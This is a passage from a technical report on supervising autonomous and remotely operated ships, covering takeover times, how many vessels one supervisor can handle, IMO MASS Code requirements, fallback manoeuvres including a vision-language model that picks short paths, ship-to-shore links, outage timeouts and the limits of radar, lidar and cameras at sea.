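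Surroundings also affect how long a takeover takes. In one experiment in the car review, young drivers with no other task took over in 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A supervisor may likewise need longer to take over near a busy port than on the open sea, so tests in quiet waters would give too favourable a result.

How quickly people take over also depends on how much time they have. Drivers with a longer time budget generally take over more slowly but perform better, up to a point. If the request comes very early, they may see no reason for it and treat it as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore propose predicting the takeover time for each situation and adding a buffer, instead of using one fixed budget.

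Simulator results call for some caution. Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 cases that four manufacturers reported, less than half the 2.72 seconds in the wider literature. They take the gap as a sign that real cars and simulators can give substantially different results. The difference may not be in the same direction for ships.

### When one supervisor has several ships

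Researchers who study how many robots one person can handle use a number called fan-out:

*F* = *N* ÷ *I* + 1

The neglect time, *N*, is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and the interaction time, *I*, is how long the person spends on it before moving on. If a ship can sail unattended for 50 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of attention, one supervisor can handle 50 ÷ 10 + 1 = 6 ships. These figures match Porathe's description of the MUNIN project's plan.

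*Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface* (Arholm, 2019) gives a different version of the plan, in which the operator would spend five minutes on each of the six ships and then monitor all of them passively for half an hour. With 5 minutes of attention per ship and 55 without, the formula would allow 12 ships, so this version keeps half the hour in reserve. Arholm also points out that the project's report does not explain how it arrived at six ships or tested the schedule.

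The formula assumes that each ship needs attention at predictable times, that every visit takes the same amount of time, and that the supervisor loses no time switching between ships. Routine checks come fairly close to meeting these assumptions, but alerts do not, because two can arrive at once and a ship in trouble may be unable to wait.

Suppose each ship near a port needs help 20 times in 100 hours, as the coastal ship did in its first season, and each intervention takes 15 minutes. Each ship then takes up 5 per cent of the supervisor's time, and the fan-out formula allows 20 ships (285 ÷ 15 + 1).

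With three such ships, there is about a 10 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²) that the supervisor is already busy with one of the other two when an alert arrives. With six ships, the chance is about 23 per cent. If the supervisor is busy and finishes that intervention before starting the next, the new alert waits up to 15 minutes, and 7.5 minutes on average.

In the head-on encounter with an alert at 6 miles, 7.5 minutes is also the longest the ship can wait, so about half of the waits would be too long. The supervisor would therefore be late for about 5 per cent of such alerts with three ships and 11 per cent with six, even though the formula allows 20. These estimates leave out alerts that queue behind one another, which would make the waits longer.

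The supervisor can shorten the wait by leaving the first ship as soon as it is safe, or by passing one ship to a colleague. MUNIN's plan included back-office operators for complex incidents that the first operator could not correct immediately. But a second person helps less if many ships need attention at once, as they might when fog covers a stretch of coast. The calculation above assumed that ships get into trouble independently.

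Experiments give some support for caution. Arholm divided 13 participants into groups that monitored one, three or six simulated vessels through an early version of a control centre's interface. Those with three or six vessels felt less aware of the situation and reported a higher workload than those with one. With about four people in each group, the experiment is weak evidence of how many vessels a better interface could support. *Foundation models on the bridge* reports no known published demonstration of one operator supervising several vessels acceptably in realistic conditions.

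### What IMO requires

IMO does not specify a takeover time in seconds. Under section 8.7 of its Code, the crew or remote operator should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation, assume responsibility and exercise control. Under section 10.7, the software should let them take over in a time frame that minimises risk and disruption.

A single minimum time for takeover would suit few ships, since supervisors of the barge and the freighter already have different amounts of time to take over. But without one, two owners could both claim to provide ample time based on very different evidence. A flag state could make their claims comparable by asking each owner for the shortest time budget in each situation, the measured takeover times, and the share of tests in which the supervisor was late.

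Under Section 8.7, operators should also "always be able and prepared to take over" from autonomous functions. A supervisor who is busy with another ship would find this hard. The approval and manning chapters set no maximum number of ships per supervisor, but IMO notes that adding a second ship to a ROC approved for one may require a review of the approval. When an emergency alarm sounds, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to control the ship until the emergency is over, so a ROC with six ships needs a plan for supervising the other five during that time.

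The supervisor must also be able to override the automation. Under section 16.5, this should be possible from any place where someone can control navigation. The override should be simple to operate and independent of the systems it controls, and it should let the supervisor take control immediately. An override that ran through the navigation computer, for example, would fail if that computer froze.

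*Foundation models on the bridge* quotes the 2024 draft as requiring that navigation automation be capable of being overridden "at all times". The adopted section omits those words. Even with controls that respond immediately, a takeover can be delayed while the supervisor works out what to do. A supervisor may need two minutes to find out which way to push a joystick that responds within a second.

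### Buying time with a fallback

If the supervisor cannot be ready in time, the ship's own systems have to keep it safe in the meantime. Section 8.4 of IMO's Code says that the fallback response should be predefined and testable, and cover both entering and recovering from the fallback state. The response should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the environment. Depending on the risk assessment, the ship may need more than one independent fallback state at any time. Section 8.5 calls for contingency plans in case the fallback fails.

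In the barge example, a fallback that stops the ship could give the supervisor more than an hour to take over, instead of 150 seconds. The alert comes when the barge is about 1,660 metres ahead, and the simple controller described earlier can stop the ship in about 635 metres, leaving a gap of about 1,000 metres. Even if the thrusters then failed and the wind pushed the ship towards the barge at half a knot, the ship would take more than an hour to reach it.

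Stopping gains much less time in the head-on encounter, because the freighter keeps coming. If the coastal ship starts to brake at 3 miles, the gap narrows to 2 miles after 3 minutes and 17 seconds, which gives the supervisor only 47 seconds more than if the ship had kept its speed. By then the ship has almost stopped and can no longer turn quickly, because a rudder has little effect without water flowing past it. A better fallback would be an early turn to starboard (right), which the collision regulations require of both ships in a head-on encounter.

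Stopping is dangerous in other places too. A ship that stops in a narrow channel may be hit from behind. A ship that stops off a coast in an onshore wind may drift aground if it cannot hold its position. In a crossing encounter where the other vessel has to give way, the coastal ship should normally keep its course and speed, so a sudden stop could put it in the path the other vessel has chosen. IMO wants the crew ashore or the automation to be able to anchor the ship during a fallback, but this works only where the water is shallow enough and the anchor holds.

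Designers need several fallbacks, a rule for choosing among them, and a trigger for starting one. IMO ties the fallback state to leaving the operational envelope, but a ship may still be inside its envelope when its supervisor fails to respond. Since the envelope includes the division of tasks between people and systems, the designer could add a limit such as "the supervisor has control within two minutes of a request". Missing that limit would then trigger the fallback, as a radar failure would.

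### A fallback that takes account of meaning

A rule about distance is not enough to avoid some hazards. For example, a blue and white flag on a buoy can mean that divers are in the water nearby. Collision-avoidance software that detects only a small object may avoid the buoy but steer over the divers. *Foundation models on the bridge* presents Semantic Lookout, experimental software that chooses a short manoeuvre in such situations while the supervisor takes over.

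After an alert, the software takes one picture from a forward camera and identifies the water in it. It draws and numbers up to 15 short, straight paths that stay on the water with some clearance. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, then chooses either one of the paths or holding position. The boat follows the chosen path at one knot until the supervisor takes over or the alert clears. If the model takes too long, returns an unusable answer or has no clear path available, the boat holds its position and notifies the ROC.

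The model cannot produce a route across land, but it can still choose badly. The researchers tested its choices on 40 harbour scenes from the camera of milliAmpère, a small research vessel. Ten showed a diver flag, ten a person in the water, ten a fire and ten a warning sign. They used an image generator to add the fires and signs, some of which would have been dangerous to stage.

They first tested how well language models could describe the hazard, why it mattered and what to do, with another language model grading the answers from 0 to 1. The highest score was 0.87, which one version of GPT-5 took 59 seconds to reach and another took 30 seconds. GPT-4.1 did nearly as well, scoring 0.83 in 5.7 seconds. In the head-on encounter, the ships would close by almost 0.4 miles in 59 seconds.

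The models did worst when the hazard was hard to see. Sixty-four per cent of the descriptions of diver flags scored in the lowest quarter of all answers, compared with 1 per cent of the descriptions of fires. The models often overlooked the flag or mistook it for an ordinary buoy, but sometimes still gave sensible general advice, such as to slow down. A supervisor who read only the advice might not realise that the model had missed the divers.

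The researchers then compared the chosen paths with human judgement. For each scene, at least 11 people marked every option they found acceptable and picked the best. An option counted as acceptable if at least 60 per cent of them marked it. The researchers also tested simple rules that use only geometry, and the table shows two of these rules.

| Method | Chose an acceptable option | Chose one of the best options | Typical time per answer |
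|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting, majority of three answers | 68% | 48% | 16 seconds |
| Always hold position | 45% | 38% | Almost none |
| Always take the path farthest to starboard | 50% | 13% | Almost none |

The model did better than the simple rules, but with 40 scenes the size of its advantage is uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for its acceptable choices runs from 52 to 80 per cent, and the one for holding position from 31 to 60 per cent. The model chose an option that did not count as acceptable in 13 of the 40 scenes. It was better at describing hazards than at choosing a path. The researchers did not compare it with a full collision-avoidance system with radar.

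For the ten fire scenes, the researchers simulated where each choice would take the boat. After ten seconds, the model's choices had brought it 0.3 metres closer to the fire on average, and after a minute they had taken it 3.5 metres farther away. Keeping the same course brought it 4.3 metres closer, so the model did better than that, but its average gain over holding position was small. Results for single scenes after a minute ranged from 0.9 metres closer to 19.5 metres farther away.

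Finally, the researchers ran the whole sequence five times on the water with a diver flag. A person triggered the alert, the model took about 30 seconds to choose a path, and an operator in the ROC then took control and brought the vessel to the dock. The runs showed that the parts work together on a real vessel, but they did not test whether the system would have raised the alert itself. The operators wanted shorter text, hazards marked in the camera picture, and a constant, clear display of who was in control.

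The joystick in these runs transfers control from the automation to the operator gradually. When the operator first moves it, the software adds the operator's command, at half strength, to the automation's. It then fades out the automation and raises the operator's command to full strength. This smooths the change and lets the automation resume if the signal fails partway through. Under the adopted Code, a flag state would have to decide whether such a mixture gives the operator immediate control, and whether an override that depends on it is independent enough.

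The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be faster or better at noticing flags. The researchers also accessed the models through online services. Unless the model runs on board, a ship that loses its connection could lose both its supervisor and the software meant to choose a safe manoeuvre in the supervisor's absence.

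## How the link between ship and shore limits supervision

All the takeover times above start when an alert reaches a person. On an unmanned ship, the alert first has to travel ashore, and the supervisor's command has to travel back. In the barge example, if the link fails for a minute at the same moment as the radar, the ship turns too late, as it would if the monitor had taken a minute longer to detect the radar failure.

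### What travels over the link

The table shows invented traffic for the coastal ship as it approaches a port.

| Traffic | Direction | Megabits a second | What the supervisor loses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, speed and machinery data | To shore | 0.02 | Where the ship is and how it is running |
| Alerts | To shore | Under 0.01 | The request for help |
| Radar picture | To shore | 2 | The surrounding traffic |
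| Four camera streams | To shore | 24 | A way to check what the software has detected |
| Commands | To ship | Under 0.01 | Any way to intervene |

Video makes up more than nine-tenths of the data the ship sends to shore, while the most urgent messages are tiny. If the link has too little bandwidth, urgent messages can get stuck behind the video. For example, if 20 megabits of video are waiting and the link has slowed to 2 megabits a second, an alert at the back of the queue leaves the ship ten seconds late.

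Delay in the link matters most when an operator is steering the ship from shore. Half a second is trivial for a supervisor who needs two minutes to take control, but an operator docking the ship by joystick is reacting to where the ship was half a second ago, and may overcorrect. Variation in the delay, called jitter, is harder to handle than a constant delay because the operator can't learn to allow for it.

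Packet loss, in which some of the data never arrive, makes video break up or freeze. A frozen picture of an empty sea is dangerous because it looks like a live one. Software can resend a lost alert or command, but this adds delay. During an outage, nothing gets through. This is the greatest danger for a supervisor on call, who may not know that the ship has sent a request for help.

### The age of information

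Delay alone does not show how old the supervisor's picture is, because the picture also ages between updates. Age of information is the time since the newest received data were measured. If *u*(*t*) is the time of that measurement, the age at time *t* is

*Δ*(*t*) = *t* − *u*(*t*)

Suppose the coastal ship sends its position every 10 seconds and each message takes 1 second to arrive. The position is 1 second old on arrival and 11 seconds old just before the next one replaces it. With an interval *T* and a delay *d*, the average age is

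*d* + *T* ÷ 2 = 1 + 5 = 6 seconds

At 12 knots the ship covers about 6 metres in 1 second, 37 metres in 6 seconds and 68 metres in 11 seconds. A faster link would help little here. Halving the delay reduces the average age of the data from 6 seconds to 5.5, whereas sending updates twice as often reduces it to 3.5.

Lost updates make the picture older. If each update has an independent chance *p* of getting lost and the ship does not resend it, the average age becomes

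*d* + *T*(1 + *p*) ÷ 2(1 − *p*)

With one update in five lost, that is 8.5 seconds.

During a 60-second outage the ship travels 370 metres. The supervisor misses six updates, so the newest position on the screen is 71 seconds old by the time the next update arrives. The ship is then about 440 metres from where the screen shows it. If another vessel is approaching head-on at the same speed, the gap between them has shrunk by about 880 metres, nearly half a nautical mile.

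A display can correct for some of the delay by projecting the ship's position forward from its last known course and speed, which works until the ship turns. It should also show the age of each item, calculated from a time stamp that the ship adds when it takes the measurement, because a stamp added on arrival would leave out the transmission time. The clocks on ship and shore have to agree, since a ship's clock that runs 3 seconds fast makes all its data look 3 seconds newer than they are.

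### Mobile networks and satellites

Near the coast, a ship can use the same mobile networks as phones on land. Farther out, it needs satellites. Those in low orbit, such as SpaceX's Starlink, pass quickly overhead, so the ship's terminal has to keep switching between them. Geostationary satellites stay about 35,800 kilometres above one point on the equator, so a radio signal takes at least 0.24 seconds to go up and back down. A command and its confirmation therefore take at least 0.48 seconds.

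*FjordLink* (Denizer, Dohse and Landsiedel, 2025) compared Starlink with two 5G mobile networks over four months on a research vessel in Kiel Fjord, Germany. The researchers tried to send 50 megabits a second, which they consider enough for several high-definition cameras. The table shows their results while the vessel was moving.

| Link | Median round-trip delay | Delay exceeded by the slowest 1% | Average upload, megabits a second |
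|---|---|---|---|
| 5G that also uses 4G frequencies | 38 ms | 450 ms | 49 |
| Standalone 5G | 41 ms | 1,376 ms | 41 |
| Starlink | 46 ms | 82 ms | 36 |

The medians are nearly equal, but the slow cases differ greatly. The coastal ship's limits allow a round-trip delay of 1.0 second, which standalone 5G would have exceeded in more than 1% of measurements. These slow measurements were probably clustered, because 5G got worse as the vessel moved away from the base stations. The link could therefore be unusable for several minutes even if the average delay for the voyage was very low.

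In port, the slowest 1 per cent of measurements on standalone 5G began at only 118 milliseconds, while Starlink was somewhat slower than it had been under way. The two kinds of link are therefore weaker in different conditions, which is a good reason to carry both.

*Considerations on data capacity in 5G networks for MASS vessel communication* (2025), from the research institute SINTEF and the manufacturer Kongsberg Maritime, concludes that public 5G networks lack the upload capacity needed to control ships remotely outside the usual coverage areas. Operators configure these networks mainly for downloads, whereas ships mostly send data. This conclusion does not contradict the results from Kiel, where the vessel stayed within a 17-kilometre stretch of the fjord.

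Kalliovaara, Talmola and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Mobile Network Quality for Remotely Operated and Autonomous Vessels*, measured signals along a ferry route through the Finnish and Swedish archipelago. Frequencies below 1 gigahertz gave reliable coverage among the islands, while higher frequencies, which carry more data, added capacity near the shore. They warn that limited upload capacity may hinder high-resolution video and that several vessels operating at once could congest the network. A ship may therefore receive a strong signal but still lack the capacity to send video from four cameras to shore.

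A link between ship and shore can meet a limit on delay and still be unfit for steering a ship. Bokern, Piotrowski and Steidel (2025), in *Advancing Remote Control Capabilities for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, steered a test vessel in a harbour over two mobile networks and found that the signal weakened near cranes and dry docks. Commands took 283 milliseconds on average over 5G and 625 over 4G, both within the 1,000-millisecond limit that the paper uses from guidance by the classification society Bureau Veritas. But the 4G network lost 15 to 24 per cent of the video packets, compared with 3 to 5 per cent on 5G, and the connection failed when a second control station joined.

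*A First Look at Starlink Maritime on Cruise Ships* (Zhao, Malekinasab and Pan, 2026) reports Starlink's performance on two voyages, one near the Bahamas in December 2025 and one in the Adriatic in July 2026. The delay between the ship and Starlink's gateway on land stayed at about 20 milliseconds. The terminals on the first ship recorded 44 outages in 83.5 hours, about one every two hours, and those on the second recorded 364 in 131.7 hours, about one every 22 minutes. Most outages lasted a second or less.

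On the second ship, obstructions blocking the terminal's view of the sky caused 84 of the outages, mostly while the ship lay beside a bridge in Dubrovnik. One of these outages lasted about six seconds. The terminal tried several satellites, but the link recovered only at the next scheduled switch, which Starlink makes every 15 seconds. Each ship had several terminals, so an outage of one did not necessarily interrupt a passenger's connection.

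Zhao and colleagues also found that the equipment on board added delay. On the larger ship, the slowest 5 per cent of messages from a passenger's cabin to the gateway took at least 110 milliseconds, while the satellite link typically took 21. A cargo ship has no passenger traffic on its network, but its owner should still measure delay from the ship's control computer to the supervisor's desk instead of relying on the antenna's own figure.

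Much longer outages also happen. According to *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Marine Link and based on internal documents, a global Starlink failure in August 2025 halted a United States Navy test with two dozen unmanned vessels for almost an hour. In an hour the coastal ship travels 12 nautical miles. A second Starlink terminal would not have helped, and a supervisor with several ships on the same service would have lost contact with all of them at once. The earlier estimates of how many ships one person can handle assumed that ships get into trouble independently, which would not be true during such an outage.

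The Navy had also found in April 2025 that Starlink performed poorly when operators controlled many craft at once. Together with the failed 4G connection in the harbour, this suggests that an owner should test the link with the whole fleet connected, because a test with one ship could give a misleadingly good result.

The coastal ship could use a geostationary link from a different satellite operator as a third connection. The link's half-second delay would make joystick steering awkward, but the ship could still send its position and alerts, which need almost no bandwidth.

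### What the MASS Code asks of the link

In Chapter 17 of its Code, IMO asks for connectivity good enough to monitor or control the ship effectively, taking into account bandwidth, data integrity, reliability, resilience, delay, and the weather and sea conditions that affect the link. But the chapter sets no minimum bandwidth, maximum delay or maximum outage length. The owner has to propose these limits, and the flag state has to judge them when it approves the ship.

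The requirements should differ between voyage phases and modes of operation. For the coastal ship they might look like this, with invented figures again.

| Phase and mode | Upload, megabits a second | Oldest acceptable data | Longest silence before the ship responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open water, autonomy on call | 0.1 | 60 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Busy coastal water, constant watch | 8 | 5 seconds | 30 seconds |
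| Docking by remote control | 26 | 0.5 seconds | 1 second |

A single set of limits for the link would not suit every part of the voyage. The Bureau Veritas guidance that Bokern and colleagues cite allows a video delay of 2,500 milliseconds. At a docking speed of 1 knot, the ship moves 1.3 metres in that time, which could be the whole gap between hull and quay.

IMO wants the owner to rank data by priority in advance so that the most important data still get through when capacity falls. If the coastal ship's link drops from 26 to 8 megabits a second, the ship could keep sending alerts, position, radar and one camera feed, and drop the other three. Bokern and colleagues had not yet built such a ranking into their test system, and they take the lost connection as evidence that one is needed.

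The link should also keep its capacity after any single failure. If docking needs 26 megabits a second and the ship has 5G and Starlink, each must be able to carry the full load alone. Starlink averaged 32 megabits a second in port in Denizer and colleagues' tests, but with a standard deviation of 17, so it would often fall short. The owner could use fewer cameras, add another link or keep people on board for docking. Two links that share a router or a power supply would also fail to meet the requirement, even if they use different satellites and masts.

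IMO expects the owner to monitor the link against the stated requirements and respond when it degrades or fails, using a fallback if necessary. Remote operators should be able to see the state of the link, and the ship's machinery should tolerate its loss. Because radio coverage is part of the operational envelope, a ship can leave the envelope by sailing into an area without coverage, even in good weather and with all its equipment working.

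A map of signal quality from earlier voyages can show the supervisor known dead spots, but the network can also change while the ship stays still. While the cruise ship in the Adriatic was berthed in Bari, Starlink moved the ship's traffic from a gateway in Sofia to one in Milan, which changed the ship's internet address. A ROC that used the old address to reach the ship would have had to find the new one.

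### What has to be decided on board

A decision can wait for the shore only if the time budget *B* is longer than the worst outage the designer plans for, *O*, plus the supervisor's whole response, *R*:

*B* > *O* + *R*

In the head-on encounter with an alert at 6 miles, 10 minutes were available and the response took 2.5, so the ship could tolerate an outage of 7.5 minutes. With an alert at 3 miles, it could tolerate none. If the designer has to allow for an hour-long outage like the one in August 2025, the ship needs to be able to handle, without help from shore, every problem that could cause harm within about an hour.

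The ship therefore has to be able to detect obstacles, avoid collisions and start a fallback using its own computers, and the runtime monitors have to run on board too. If a computer ashore searched the video for small boats, an outage would stop both the search and the alert. Decisions with longer deadlines, such as choosing another port because a storm is due tomorrow, can still be made ashore.

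The ship also needs a plan for losing the link. The MUNIN project planned for the ship to stop. Porathe, in *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, argues that the best response depends on where the ship is. In mid-ocean, with no other vessel within 30 nautical miles, it can carry on for a while. In a busy lane in the English Channel, it should check for ships coming up from behind, leave the lane, and then stop while broadcasting a recorded message by radio. While the link is down, the automation has to choose between such responses by itself, and Porathe accepts that its decision is final.

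### Why silence is ambiguous

When data stop arriving, the screen ashore looks the same whether the ship has lost all power, its antenna has failed, the satellite network is down or someone has unplugged a cable in the ROC. The supervisor therefore cannot tell from the screen whether to call for a tug, warn nearby vessels or wait ten seconds.

Information from outside the link can help supervisors work out the ship's condition. If a coastal station still receives the ship's broadcast position, and it is moving along the planned track, the ship probably has power and steering. This is good evidence but not proof, since a separate transmitter may keep broadcasting after the navigation computer has frozen, and a broadcast position can be false. A harbour radar or the crew of a nearby vessel could confirm what the ship is doing.

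The ship's messages may reach the shore while the replies get lost, so the supervisor sees a normal display and does not know that the ship cannot receive commands. To detect this, each side can send short numbered messages, called heartbeats, at regular intervals, each including the number of the last heartbeat received from the other side. If the ship's heartbeats keep arriving but still acknowledge number 412 when the shore has sent number 430, the supervisor knows that the shore's messages are not getting through.

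If the radio equipment generates the heartbeat, it shows only that the radio works. The navigation software should supply part of each message, such as a counter it advances every second, so that the heartbeat changes or stops when that software freezes.

### How long to wait

A timeout is how long the receiver waits for a heartbeat before treating the link as lost. If heartbeats are sent once a second and one in five is lost, roughly the share of video packets lost on the 4G network in the harbour, independent losses would produce three missed heartbeats in a row about 23 times an hour. Five in a row would occur about once an hour, and ten in a row about once in 140 days. Real losses come in clusters, as the six-second interruption in Dubrovnik shows, so the owner has to set the timeout from records of actual outages.

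The next table uses an invented 1,000-hour record for the coastal ship at 12 knots. A fallback counts as needless if the link came back within a minute.

| Timeout | Distance covered before the ship responds | Fallbacks | Needless fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 12 m | 400 | 394 |
| 10 seconds | 62 m | 50 | 45 |
| 30 seconds | 185 m | 12 | 8 |
| 5 minutes | 1,850 m | 1 | 0 |

With the shortest timeout, the ship would start a fallback every two and a half hours, almost always unnecessarily. Each fallback could disrupt other traffic, and the supervisor would learn to ignore the alert. With the longest timeout, the ship would travel a nautical mile without the supervision its approval may depend on.

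How long the ship can safely wait for a lost link to return depends on what the supervisor is doing. If the supervisor is docking the ship by joystick at 1 knot when the link fails, the last command stays in force until the timeout. With the braking assumed earlier, the ship needs 4.4 metres to stop from that speed. If the quay is 10 metres ahead, the timeout can be almost 11 seconds. At 5 metres, it can be little more than 1 second, and in a six-second interruption like the one in Dubrovnik, the ship would hit the quay unless it stopped itself.

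The owner can ease the conflict by having the ship respond to a lost link in stages. In coastal water, for example, the supervisor's display could mark the data as old after 2 seconds without contact, and the ship could switch to its backup link after 5 seconds, slow down after 15 and start the fallback after 30. A short interruption would then only mark the data as old. If the interruption lasted long enough to start the fallback, the ship would already be moving more slowly, which would give the fallback more room.

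The system also needs rules for restoring shore control after an outage. A command to turn to port may be right when the supervisor sends it but dangerous when it arrives a minute later, so each command should have an expiry time after which the ship discards it. The ship should not return control to shore as soon as it receives a heartbeat signal, because a weak link may come and go. IMO wants it to be clear both on board and ashore where control currently lies, and does not allow control from two places at once. After an outage, the supervisor should therefore have to request control again and wait for the ship to confirm.

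### A copy of the ship's software ashore

Porathe proposes a way to keep the supervisor informed during short outages. The ROC would run an exact copy of the ship's decision software and feed it the same data, including sensor readings and the broadcasts of nearby vessels, so the copy should make the same decisions. When the link fails, the screen would switch to a simulation steered by the copy. Broadcasts that other ships and coastal stations pick up might keep part of the traffic picture current.

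The simulated copy is better than projecting the ship's last course in a straight line, because it also predicts planned turns and avoiding action. If the ship was about to pass behind a tanker, the supervisor would see this in the simulation. But Porathe expects the simulation to become obsolete quickly, and his proposal is desk research that he had not tested with operators.

The copy becomes inaccurate as soon as the ship detects something that the shore has not. Suppose that 20 seconds into a 60-second outage, the coastal ship's radar finds a small boat with no transmitter, and the ship turns 30 degrees to starboard. The copy does not include the boat, so it holds its course. When the link returns, the copy is about 130 metres from the real ship. The position error is modest, but the supervisor has been seeing the wrong heading and no sign of the boat. If the outage lasts five minutes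 and the ship keeps to its new course, the error grows to about 900 metres.

Changes in wind or current during the outage would also cause the simulated and real ships to diverge, as would a software update installed on only one of them. A fault on board is more serious. If the ship has lost its engine along with its link, the simulation will keep showing a healthy ship under way when the supervisor most needs to suspect a fault. The display should therefore label the simulation clearly, show its age, and surround the simulated ship with a growing area in which the real one might be. The simulation should also disappear after a fixed time, which the owner could choose by comparing simulated and real positions after earlier outages.

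Bandwidth is another obstacle. An exact copy needs every input the original receives, including full radar and camera data, which the link may be unable to carry even when the connection is good. The ship could instead send only a list of the vessels its software has detected. The copy would then reproduce the ship's decisions about those vessels, but it could not check whether the ship had missed any others.

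### Under water

Underwater vehicles without a cable are hard to supervise because they have only a very limited link to the support ship. Seawater absorbs radio waves within a short distance, so the vehicles have to communicate by sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres a second. A message from a vehicle 3 kilometres away takes 2 seconds to reach the ship, and the answer takes another 2.

The low data rate is usually a bigger problem than the delay. Suppose the acoustic link carries 1,000 bits a second. A 100-byte report with position, depth, battery charge and a fault code takes 0.8 seconds to send. A compressed photograph of 1 megabit takes about 17 minutes, and one second of the coastal ship's video would take nearly seven hours. The supervisor can learn that the vehicle has detected an obstacle, but can't see the obstacle in time to identify it.

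When the vehicle is out of acoustic range, the supervisor has to wait until it surfaces and can use a satellite. The formula for age of information still applies. If the vehicle surfaces every six hours and there is almost no delay, the supervisor's information is three hours old on average. At 3 knots, the vehicle travels 18 nautical miles between contacts.

The supervisor therefore has to settle everything urgent before the dive, including the route, the maximum depth, the minimum height above the seabed and the battery charge at which the vehicle must turn back. During the dive, the vehicle checks its measurements against these limits and, if it reaches one, starts a fallback on its own, often floating to the surface. Even surfacing needs planning, because there may be ice or a ship overhead. After the dive, the supervisor can study the recordings and change the next plan.

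Such a vehicle is normally silent while submerged, so silence indicates a possible problem only when the vehicle fails to surface and make contact after six hours. Even then, the supervisor knows only that it is late. It may be on the seabed, caught in a net or afloat with a broken antenna. If its course is unknown, it could be anywhere within 18 nautical miles of its last position, an area of about 3,500 square kilometres. If it could send its 100-byte report by sound every ten minutes, the search area would be less than 3 square kilometres, provided a receiver had been close enough to detect the last report.

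## What sensors and remote supervisors miss at sea

Even a perfect link can deliver only what the ship's instruments have measured. The supervisor therefore needs to know what each instrument can detect and whether it gives any sign when conditions exceed its limits.

### How each source of information fails

An autonomous ship typically has four kinds of sensor and a radio receiver for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity and position.

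| Source | What it provides | What degrades it at sea | Whether the ship can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Distance and direction of objects that reflect radio waves | Echoes from waves and heavy rain, blind sectors, other radars | Yes if the transmitter fails, no if wave echoes hide a boat |
| Camera | A picture in visible light | Fog, darkness, glare, rain and salt | Usually if the picture is black or white, less reliably in haze |
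| Lidar | Distance to nearby surfaces, timed with laser pulses | Fog, rain and spray | Partly, because droplets cause echoes close to the ship |
| Satellite positioning | The ship's own position and the time | Jamming and false signals | Usually if signals disappear, often not if they are false |
| AIS | What other ships broadcast about themselves | Ships that do not transmit, and false positions | No, unless another sensor finds the ship |

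Radar is the most dependable of these sensors in bad weather. *Performance Evaluation of Multi-Modal Radar Signal Processing in Dense Co-Existent Environments* notes that it keeps working in spray, rain and fog. In harbours, however, interference from other radars and reflections from structures can hide a real echo or make the radar show an object that isn't there.

Small craft are hard to detect by radar in waves. A low fibreglass boat reflects little of the signal, and the waves around it may return echoes just as strong. Software can filter out the wave echoes, but a strong filter may remove the boat as well. The supervisor then sees a cleaner picture without the boat, and the radar still passes its self-test because the transmitter and receiver work.

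Gaps in coverage are easier to deal with because the designer knows about them in advance. On an unmanned vessel described in *Context-Aware Sensor Modeling for Asynchronous Multi-Sensor Tracking in Stone Soup* (2026), the radar covered distances from 50 to 1,612 metres, with a 65-degree blind sector astern. The lidar was reliable up to 50 metres and gave weaker coverage up to 80, so neither sensor could detect a boat 100 metres directly astern. A display can shade such an area so that the supervisor doesn't mistake it for empty water.

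Rain of only 2 millimetres an hour can cut lidar's range from 2 kilometres to 1.2, according to *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles*. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* puts the chance of detecting a distant object in heavy rain below 50 per cent. Both sources deal with road vehicles, whose lidar constantly receives echoes from the road and buildings, so a sudden lack of echoes suggests a fault. Open water may return almost no echoes, so an empty scan at sea can mean either that there are no obstacles or that the lidar is failing to detect them.

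Visibility at sea is similarly hard to judge from a camera's pictures. Most methods for estimating it use the dark channel prior, an assumption that nearly every small patch of a clear outdoor picture contains something dark in at least one colour. Haze lightens these dark points. According to *Bridging the Gap Between Image Restoration and Navigational Safety in Hazy Conditions* (2026), the assumption often fails at sea, where a patch of pale sky or bright water may contain nothing dark even on a clear day. Learned methods need pictures of the same scene with and without haze, which are very hard to obtain on real water, so the paper uses pictures generated with a game engine.

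The coastal ship has a separate visibility meter, but such meters typically measure the air beside the ship and can miss a fog bank a mile ahead. A check of the camera's average brightness can also miss glare, because the average may stay acceptable when a low sun whites out a tenth of the picture and hides everything in that direction.

One practical way to check a camera is to see whether it detects an object known to be there. The *Report of the Market Survey of Maritime Electro-Optical Sensors and AI Assistance*, from Germany's maritime and hydrographic agency (BSH), describes a 2023 trial that included a standard buoy-detection test. The coastal ship could repeat this test with every charted buoy it passes. If the camera normally detects a certain buoy at 1,500 metres but today detects it only at 700, something has reduced the camera's range.

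AIS offers no such check for boats that carry no transmitter or have switched it off. SWZ Maritime's *LR assesses AI navigation tech in live trial* (2026) describes a Lloyd's Register trial on an ordinary container ship voyage in the Mediterranean. A commercial camera system detected close or faint targets that the traditional systems did not always show, including small craft and vessels without AIS. The trial covered one voyage of 828 nautical miles, which is too little to estimate how often a ship without such cameras would miss a boat.

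### A camera test in rain, fog and glare

Most public collections of maritime images come mainly from clear weather, according to *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026). Liang, Bao and colleagues (2026) describe an exception in *WUTDet*. Their collection, gathered over three months from a 35-metre supply vessel in the waters around Zhoushan, China, contains 100,576 images with 381,378 labelled ships. They trained 20 detectors on four-fifths of the images and tested them on the rest.

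Each detector's score is its average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how many ships the detector finds, how many false detections it makes and how closely it outlines each ship. The table shows the best detector's results.

| Condition | Test images | Average precision | Difference from normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 14,688 | 71.9 | – |
| Rain | 694 | 65.5 | −6.4 |
| Glare | 900 | 70.7 | −1.2 |
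| Low light | 578 | 72.9 | +1.0 |
| Fog | 3,380 | 72.9 | +1.0 |

Rain reduced every detector's score by 5 to 9 points. The paper describes a decline in fog, but in its figures every detector scored higher in fog than in normal conditions.

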